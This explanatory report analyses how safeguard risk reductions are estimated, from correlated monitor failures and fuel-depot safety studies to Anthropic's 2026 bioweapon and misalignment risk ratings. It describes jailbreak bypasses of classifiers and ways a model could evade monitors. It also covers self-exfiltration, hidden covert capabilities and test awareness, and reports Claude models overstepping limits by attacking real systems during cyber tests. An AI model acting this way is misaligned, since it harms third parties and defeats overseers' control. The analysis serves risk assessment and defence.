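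The standard has a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing a beta-factor, such as whether the components are physically separate, use different designs and have different maintenance staff. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The 20% in the example is therefore high for plant equipment, but two monitors built on the same language model could easily share more of their failures than that. The beta-factor model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once, so it cannot represent a weakness that affects only two monitors out of three.

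Safeguards can fail together even without a common fault, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all damaging changes are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two monitors misses 2% of the obvious ones and 18% of the subtle ones. Each monitor misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives a 1% chance that both miss a change. But even if the monitors are independent within each group, together they miss 0.04% of the obvious changes and 3.24% of the subtle ones, an average of 1.64%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports a test of seven defences against attempts to make a language model break its rules. The defences failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and nearly all the links between their failures disappeared when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty.

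Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about 1 in 60. If their errors had been independent and each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000.

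Using monitors from different suppliers makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more errors in common, but so did models that were individually more accurate. A company that picks the two best monitors on the market may therefore get two that miss the same things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where the choice of supplier may make no difference: if a filter on users' requests cannot read Telugu written in Latin letters, the filter on the model's answers may not be able to either.

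Whether safeguards fail independently matters most when a safety argument relies on many of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each with a 10% chance of failure. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. From a theoretical comparison of seven real techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many share the same ways of failing. This comparison isn't enough to show where the true figure lies between those extremes. For safeguards that already exist, an assessor can get a better estimate by running the same test cases through all of them and counting the cases they all miss.

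### Counting the same protection twice

Assessors can also overstate a reduction by crediting the same mitigation more than once. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies by fuel depots for Britain's safety regulator and found this error repeatedly. Some depots argued that an explosion was unlikely to catch anyone nearby because few people worked on site. They then used the same low staffing to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone, and multiplied the two probabilities.

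One depot multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 because it trained its staff and by 0.5 because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together, these credits reduced the estimated risk by a factor of ten, and the reviewers advised removing both. Training reduces risk by making operators less likely to err, so its effect should be included in the operators' failure rate. The depot had already counted operators' responses separately.

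A mitigation is particularly easy to credit twice when the figures are based on past experience. Chambers and Pearson point out that records of human error already reflect the precautions in force when the errors happened. If the company's engineers used a checklist during the reviews that produced the 1-in-10 miss rate, an assessor cannot reduce that rate again for the checklist. Similarly, if the company counted ten damaging proposals a year among those left after automatic tests had rejected some of the agent's proposals, it has already credited the tests. An assessor can catch this error by asking whether any number already in the calculation would get worse without the mitigation. If so, that number already includes some credit for it.

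### Canada's fixed deduction

Canadian federal departments use a points system to assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%; otherwise the score is unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

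Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction. With 62, it passes the threshold, and the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Earning the remaining 15 available points would not lower the score further. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a claims management system, officials using an earlier version of the tool recorded 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and the final score was still 30.

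The Canadian points do not measure the frequency of harm, so the maximum deduction of 15% does not mean 15% less risk. It cannot be compared directly with the server example, where three safeguards reduce the risk ten-thousandfold. The level is used to decide what a department must do, including how much peer review and human involvement it must arrange. A generous deduction would let departments avoid these duties by promising other measures. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also states that carrying out the required measures does not change the level. The result is therefore closer to an inherent rating than a residual one.

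When officials using the tool do not know the answer to a question, they must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. The Australian rule instead favours the higher rating.

### Credit for having a safeguard

The Canadian mitigation questions cover measures such as audit trails, privacy assessments and ways to challenge a decision. The scoring rule does not account for how well these measures work. An appeals process that corrects nine in ten wrong decisions reduces harm far more than one that corrects one in ten, but the formula would not distinguish between them.

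Assessors can also put unsupported numbers into a formula that multiplies probabilities, even though this method looks more rigorous. In the 15 depot studies, Chambers and colleagues found that assessors usually gave alarms and operators' responses a failure probability of 0.1, which they had copied from a standard without showing that it was right for their site. Chambers and Pearson mention an engineer who did not know where his company's figures for human error came from, only that the company had always used them. An assessor who uses such a number is giving credit for having an alarm or an operator, just as in a points system. Chambers and Pearson quote official guidance that recommends records from the actual operation where possible, and warns that equipment may do considerably worse there than in the manufacturer's tests.

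Collecting such records takes more work than many companies might expect. Suppose the company has successfully restored its server from the backup in all ten trials so far. A backup that failed 1 time in 10 would still pass all ten trials about 35% of the time. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10, the company should expect 0.01 damaging events a year instead of 0.001, and the rating would be medium. To be 95% confident that the backup fails less than 1 time in 100, the company would need about 300 successful trials without a failure, under conditions like those of a real emergency.

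## Crediting safeguards against deliberate misuse of AI models

Safeguards against misuse are harder to credit than a server backup, because the people they are meant to stop look for the occasions when they fail. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and its report explains in some detail how the company credited its safeguards. In August Anthropic revised that rating up to low after finding that tens of thousands of people had been using its models without the most important safeguard.

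### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

The February rating concerns individuals and small groups with modest resources who want to kill many people but lack the expertise to make a known weapon. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could start a pandemic. It expects an attacker with chemical weapons would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene.

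The risk before safeguards depends on uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift from its stronger Claude models, but its evidence was indirect. Its last controlled trial of weapons planning used an older model, Opus 4, rather than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it was rating. Its other tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic also did not know how skilled real attackers would be, and it noted that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

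*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This is limited evidence about pathogens, but it counts against assuming that a lack of laboratory skill will stop a determined amateur.

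Anthropic therefore divided its models into two groups. It judged that the weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. It made no such claim about the stronger ones, so their risk rating depends heavily on the safeguards.

Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to misuse a model would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would need a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that works on many different questions and doesn't make the model's answers much worse, so Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly or degrade the answers.

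Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether somebody could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is quite possible. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single conversation might solve them. This matters most for people who already have some training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists, in the biological misuse chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the company blocked them for using Claude in ways that "could support" weapons development, which does not establish that any of them wanted a weapon. But scientists have more training than the novices in the February assessment,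 and they may need far less than months of help.

### What protects the stronger models

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help someone make a weapon. Most other measures exist to keep the classifiers effective or to control who can use a model without them.

Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology, so Anthropic exempts them from its classifiers after a manual check. In February, one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. A separate version for the US government runs on secret networks without the classifiers, for users with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals instead of to the whole organisation.

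Anthropic also pays outsiders to find bypasses. Its bug bounty offers up to $45,000 for a new bypass that works across the whole subject, and an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Participants use a special copy of the model and try to get useful answers to eight test questions that the classifiers would normally block. Contractors search criminal forums for bypasses and stolen access keys. When Anthropic learns of a bypass, its staff decide how and how quickly to close it, weighing the danger against the cost and the inconvenience to ordinary users. Other controls protect the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model without the classifiers.

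In 2025 the company also planned to analyse conversations after the fact with slower, more accurate classifiers. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

The bounty and the repairs shorten how long a bypass works, so an estimate of how often bypasses are available already includes their effect. Crediting them separately would count the same protection twice.

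### One day in five to ten

Anthropic made such an estimate in an earlier analysis, which it quotes in the February report. It expected effective, publicly known bypasses to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counts a bypass as publicly known if somebody could find it with an ordinary internet search.

This works as a probability of failure on demand. For an attacker who arrives on a random day, the probability that a public bypass can defeat the classifiers is between 0.1 and 0.2. The classifiers therefore reduce the risk from this kind of attacker by a factor of five to ten, which is at best the bottom of the weakest reliability band in IEC 61508. Anthropic expected some further reduction because a bypass would probably make the model's answers worse, but did not quantify it.

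But attackers do not have to choose a day at random. The table shows what the same estimate implies for three kinds of attacker, assuming each day's availability is independent of the previous day's.

| Attacker | Bypass on 1 day in 10 | Bypass on 1 day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries on a single day | 10% succeed | 20% succeed |
| Needs one good day, tries daily for a month | 96% succeed | More than 99% succeed |
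| Needs help on 60 separate days | Takes about 600 days | Takes about 300 days |

The safeguard greatly slows an attacker who needs sustained help, but it offers almost no protection against a patient attacker who needs only one session. Most of the credit for the classifiers therefore depends on the assumption that attackers need months of help. If that assumption is wrong, the same figure of one day in ten justifies a much worse rating.

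The timing of failures matters as well as their frequency. A safeguard that fails one day in ten fails on about 36 days a year. If those days were scattered, they would repeatedly interrupt a novice who has to keep coming back with new questions. But a single bypass that stayed open for 36 days in a row would give the same novice more than a month of continuous help.

### The evidence in February

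Anthropic reported that it knew of no effective public bypass in more than six months. That looks much better than having a bypass available one day in ten, but how much better depends on how long a typical bypass would last. If each one lasted a day or less, six months without any would be practically impossible at that rate. If each one lasted 18 days, the same rate would mean one every six months on average, with a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

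Longer episodes are plausible because repairs were slow. Bounty participants and other testers had privately found bypasses, and Anthropic said fixing them took longer than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent. Most of the bypasses appeared to make the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially, although Anthropic described its testing of this as limited.

A clean record also depends on how thoroughly people searched for bypasses. Anthropic acknowledges that its contractors may have found none in private forums because there were none, or because the contractors never got into the right forums. According to thezvi, the August report indicates that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other channels. If one team regularly finds bypasses that others miss, a still better team would probably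 find more.

### Routes that the estimate leaves out

The fuel depot in the previous section had five routes to an explosion, and the assessor had to add them up. Anthropic likewise lists eight routes to sustained help with a weapon, one of them redacted. Only the route that uses a public bypass of the safeguards has a numerical estimate. An attacker might also find a bypass independently, buy one, obtain or steal an exempt customer's access, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that somebody else has released, or learn enough from questions that seem harmless.

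Anthropic gives reasons for thinking each of these less likely. For example, a buyer on the black market would risk detection, and the seller would have to find customers who would not report the bypass for the bounty. These arguments are sensible, but the final rating combines one number with phrases such as "unlikely, though not implausible", so a reader cannot tell whether the public bypass accounts for most of the remaining risk or very little of it.

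The February report considers the possibility that the classifiers stop running. In a footnote, Anthropic calls such a period worse than one in which a bypass is available. The company wrote, "We expect such events to be rare," but one had already been going on for about nine months.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic pays outside firms for contractors who converse with its models and judge the answers, which helps train the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what the company disclosed in August. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, nearly five times as many as held the commercial exemptions counted in February, and they generated around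 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not vetted any of these contractors itself.

The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no one was alerted. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms before April 2026, on a team paid to test the models with harmful requests.

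Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate testing by contractors, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

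This is fairly good evidence about the 62. It is weaker evidence about the testing transcripts, where someone who took the job in order to ask dangerous questions would have blended in. If staff read 30 at random and find nothing wrong, up to about one in ten of the whole group could still be a problem, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

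Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That argument again assumes that an attacker needs sustained help. Evidence about individuals would make it stronger, because a contractor could get sustained help through many short conversations, and the average was about 2,700 exchanges per person.

Anthropic now assesses the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than the very low it had published. It revised the rating because it had learned that its earlier confidence rested on an incomplete list of the places where people could reach its models, not because it had found an attack. It concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi summarises the August assessment of the risk from these weapons as low but not negligible, and agrees that the likelihood of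 similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about.

A smaller incident involved the same platforms. A few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, a more capable model than any covered in February, which was available to them without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. That figure excludes the several weeks the access had been open before an outside tip alerted the company.

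### Strength and coverage

The bounty tests how hard the classifiers are to beat where they are running. Its participants worked on a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on, so it could not have revealed the gap in coverage. Claims about a safeguard's strength and its coverage therefore need separate evidence.

A short calculation shows how the two combine. Let *c* be the share of attackers' requests that pass through the classifiers, and *p* the chance that the classifiers fail to stop one that does. The chance that a harmful request gets an answer is then

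(1 − *c*) + *c* × *p*

| Share covered (*c*) | Weaker classifiers (*p* = 0.1) | Stronger classifiers (*p* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 19% | 10.1% |

Leaving 1% of requests uncovered hardly changes the likelihood of failure with the weaker classifiers, but makes failure eleven times as likely with the stronger ones. As a developer improves its classifiers, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from requests they don't cover, and further testing of the classifiers will not reduce that risk.

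The share also has to be calculated over attackers' requests, which may be distributed very differently from ordinary traffic. Contractors might account for a tiny fraction of all conversations with Claude. But if attackers learned that contractors faced no classifiers, many would apply to become contractors, and *c* would fall even though Anthropic had changed nothing.

Coverage depends on somebody applying a setting correctly, somebody else noticing when it spreads to the wrong traffic, and the assessors knowing which routes exist. In February, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and to two cloud companies' platforms to confirm that all three blocked the same content. Such a check only finds faults on platforms that somebody has listed, and the February assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

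Evidence of a safeguard's coverage is often easier to collect than evidence of its strength. A developer can list every route by which anyone can reach a model, have someone else check the list for omissions, and send a harmless test prompt through each route every day. It can also treat an absence of flags as a warning. The later search marked more than 100 transcripts a month on average, so a platform that recorded no flags should have looked suspicious within weeks.

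### Putting numbers on the whole chain

Anthropic's estimate covers one link between an attacker's intention and a catastrophe. Other researchers have tried to calculate the rest.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk of misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, testers act as attackers and record how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. The developer uses these results to model how many real attackers would give up and how much help the rest would obtain. It repeats the exercise after release, so that the estimated risk rises when a new bypass makes an attack easier.

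Suppose testers need 40 hours to get past a safeguard, and half of would-be attackers would give up before then. If a new bypass cuts the effort to five hours, and only a tenth would give up that soon, the share who get through rises from 50% to 90%. Measuring effort accounts for patient attackers better than counting days does. But testing shows only how many hours a bypass takes, so the developer still has to guess how persistent real attackers are.

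*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites in its February report, combines historical cases, expert judgement and base rates to estimate how much AI might raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year.

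On these figures, if safeguards on every capable model stopped 80% to 90% of the additional attacks, the annual probability would be between about 0.24% and 0.32%, and AI would still account for 1,200 to 2,400 expected deaths a year. Whether that counts as "very low" is a matter of judgement, but with the numbers stated, readers could debate it. The calculation holds only if AI provides as much uplift as the scenario assumes, which nobody has established for Claude.

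In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with experienced forecasters, to estimate the annual chance of a large epidemic caused by humans. They gave estimates with and without more capable AI, and with and without safeguards. The typical specialist expected more capable AI to raise the risk several times over. The same specialists expected a combination of safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders to remove most of the increase.

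That result supports having safeguards, but it does little to help a single developer set a rating. Governments and manufacturers are responsible for DNA screening, so an AI company cannot claim credit for it. The forecasters were also asked to assume that the safeguards were in place, so they had no reason to account for a developer that had installed classifiers but exempted 50,000 people from them.

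In August, thezvi reports, Anthropic gave explicit numbers for novel weapons, which it rates separately. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk per group of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such groups.

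The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and the whole range gets a single verdict of low with substantial uncertainty. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and points out that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk to contain. Writing the numbers down let an outsider identify which ones to dispute, though it did not make them reliable.

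### Checks by outsiders

Nearly everything known about these safeguards comes from the company that built them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy behind the risk reports, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to demand an outside review of the August report but had not used it, according to The Next Web.

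Outsiders can still examine what a company publishes. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. The finding rested mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's ideas and advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons. With so few experts, one more who disagreed could plausibly have changed the conclusion.

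A common test would make it easier to compare developers. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose one with 542 questions written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some are close to the boundary. The harmless questions prevent a developer from getting a perfect score with a model that refuses to discuss biology. The specialists divided the 398 into 249 that almost nobody should get answers to and 149 that a verified scientist might legitimately ask.

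They want developers to adopt the questions as a minimum standard because safeguards differ so much between companies. An attacker refused by one model can make the same request to another, or collect pieces of an answer from several. One company's classifiers therefore get less credit for reducing the total risk than for reducing the risk from that company's own models. Anthropic's February verdict for the whole industry does not account for this, because Anthropic assumed that every developer had similar practices.

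BioTIER measures whether a model refuses direct requests. It does not measure how much effort a bypass takes, so a determined attacker could still succeed against a model that scores well. A good score would also apply only to the service tested. Running the questions through Anthropic's public service in early 2026, for example, would have revealed nothing about the contractors' platforms.

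## Rating the risk from a model's own misconduct

An AI model can also cause harm that no user asked for. Anthropic uses Claude models in its own research, where a model could alter the results of a safety experiment or leave a hidden weakness in the company's software. Anthropic rates this risk separately from misuse. In August 2026 it raised the rating from very low to low, although it thought its arguments would probably still support a rating of very low.

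Assessors can test a model's conduct thousands of times before giving it access to anything important, whereas they can't assess misuse by running experiments on people who want a biological weapon. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### Three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic calls this kind of misconduct misalignment. Under the definition that thezvi quotes, a model's computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The computation counts even if nobody can observe it. Honest mistakes do not count, so a model that deletes a database through careless coding is not misaligned in this sense.

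This makes the rating narrower than it may sound. thezvi points to recent failures at OpenAI in which most of the harm was incidental, and argues that an assessment should also cover such cases. A company deciding whether to let a model manage its servers would have to assess accidents separately.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds:

- Known misalignment is a fault that the company has reason to think exists, such as a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.
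- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, for example only when a model handles one government's documents.

For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic counts only faults severe enough to contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

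thezvi doubts that context-dependent faults are much less dangerous than pervasive ones. The narrow condition might simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Tests would miss such a fault, yet it could affect nearly everything the model does in real use.

### How the factors combine

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

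The August assessment applies this to Mythos 5 and to Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. The table shows Anthropic's judgements. The company considers the probability and harm of context-dependent misalignment together.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No claim | Somewhat low |
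| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

A reader cannot multiply these verbal ratings, but the table shows what the verdict depends on. Anthropic has already observed known misalignment, so the risk from it is low only if the harm is small and the company prevents most of that harm. The verdict on pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on its very low probability. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it.

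thezvi disagrees even with that cautious claim. If a model had a severe fault that affected much of its behaviour and nobody knew about it, the company's tests and monitors would already have missed it. An assessor should therefore expect them to do worse against this fault than against faults in general.

The total must also include routes outside the list of eight and misalignment created deliberately, for instance by tampering with training data. Otherwise it would be too low, as in the fuel depot example. Anthropic claims that its list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberate tampering is low. thezvi objects that the company wrote the list and then prepared for the items on it, so good preparation for those eight is little evidence of how it would handle a ninth.

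### Catching one attempt in many

Anthropic's case for mitigation relies partly on the expectation that a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts, that monitors would cover many of them and catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest.

Suppose monitors cover 60% of a model's actions and catch half of the harmful ones they cover. They then have a 30% chance of catching any single harmful attempt. If the model makes ten attempts and the chance of catching each is independent, the monitors have a 97% chance of catching at least one. But if the model can tell which actions the monitors cover, it can limit its harmful attempts to the other 40%, and the monitors will catch none of them, however many attempts it makes.

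Repetition also helps less when the damage is permanent. In this example, the monitors have only a 30% chance of catching the first attempt, and one success may be enough to cause it. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would catch and contain a model that copied itself to outside computers or kept running without permission. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably prevent the copying, or that the harm would be limited if it happened.

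Staff must also recognise a dangerous attempt. thezvi notes that developers already find and tolerate some misconduct, so an early sign of more serious misconduct might not stand out.

### One claim behind several factors

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The company uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. In tests, its models did poorly when they had to reason without writing down their steps, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or choose when to misbehave.

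The claim that models cannot hide misconduct does not appear in the formula, but it supports several of the factors. If it is true, clean test results are good evidence that models have no severe faults, and monitors should catch most misconduct in use. If models can hide misconduct, both arguments weaken together, just as two monitors with the same blind spot fail together.

A calculation with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose an assessor initially gives a model a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and the model then passes every test. A sound model always passes, while tests expose a misaligned one with probability *d*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is misaligned after passing is

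0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

Suppose also that monitors prevent the same share *d* of the harm once the model is in use, and that *d* is 95% if models lack covert abilities and 50% if they have them.

| | Without covert abilities | With covert abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned despite passing | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| Share of harm unmitigated | 5% | 50% |
| The two multiplied | 0.028% | 2.6% |

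Each factor is about ten times as large if models have covert abilities, so the risk is about 95 times as large. An assessor who revised only one factor would miss most of the increase. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim that models lack covert abilities were false.

Testing the claim is difficult because a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them in the tests. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit,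 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The figure does not show how much the behaviour changed, or whether it improved or worsened. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results. In the calculation above, the assessor would know that *d* should be lower but not by how much. The important quantity is how often tests expose a misaligned model, and thezvi expects such a model's awareness of testing to undermine the results much more than an ordinary model's would.

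There is some independent evidence that monitors can work. METR (2026) had a researcher test Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, and concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat if monitors could also read the models' written reasoning. Credit for monitoring therefore depends partly on models continuing to reason where monitors can see it. thezvi reports that Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. That could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

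### Why the rating rose

Anthropic thought the risk had grown even before it raised its rating in August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. The company gave the same rating in February 2026. In April, it assessed the more capable Mythos Preview and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low.

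In August, Anthropic concluded that its claims about the three kinds of misalignment implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. The limitations it listed included the possibilities that models had stronger covert abilities than it believed, that they recognised tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grew. It had also become less confident that severe misalignment would arise only through deliberate training, after a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that followed failures at OpenAI.

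The invented figures show why uncertainty about an argument can justify a higher rating. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks covert abilities. The expected risk, as a share of the harm that a misaligned model would do if nobody stopped it, is

0.9 × 0.028% + 0.1 × 2.6% ≈ 0.29%

This is about ten times the figure for a model without covert abilities, and around nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% chance that the central claim is wrong. An assessor can think the argument is probably right and still have good reason to report a higher risk than it implies. On these figures, the higher rating includes no extra caution, because it is the average across the cases where the claim is right and wrong, weighted by their probabilities.

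thezvi agrees with the "low" rating on grounds of uncertainty, and notices another reason for it. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate tampering as low, so a total that includes that risk can hardly be very low. Either the August total had to be at least low, whatever the company concluded about the other kinds, or the word meant something different in that claim.

Anthropic's February verdict on novel weapons included the uncertainty behind it, but the August label does not. The misalignment rating has since stayed at "low" for the more capable Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, tentatively agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

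### Tests with an open connection

One mitigation in the August report is sandboxing, which means isolating a model from outside systems. It matters most in cybersecurity tests, where developers measure what a model can do by turning off the safeguards that normally stop it from hacking.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this isolation failed and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

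The error undermined the isolation and also made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real targets as simulated ones. According to the company's account, quoted in a letter to it from the office of US Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Staff who believed the environment was sealed also had little reason to look for internet activity. An assessor would have been wrong to credit isolation, the model's own restraint and staff attention as three independent safeguards, because one mistake weakened them all.

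Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults before, so they were known misalignment. The August rating for known misalignment depends on limited harm and effective mitigation, but in these incidents a setup error had removed one of the main mitigations.

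Anthropic did not notice the problem for months. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office notes that an April incident went undetected for about three months, and sees no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across more transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

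The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although it depends on the initial scan having looked for the right signs and on Claude not sharing blind spots with the models it was checking.

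thezvi takes the delay as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misconduct. The company might be more alert elsewhere, for example where a model has access to its main code. But, as with the biological classifiers that were missing from the contractors' platforms, the claim needs evidence of coverage: that monitors are running, and that somebody reads what they report, in each place where models work.

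In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, then its standard practice for these tests, so there was no isolation to credit. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its August rating, so its judgement that known misalignment would do little harm did not take them into account.

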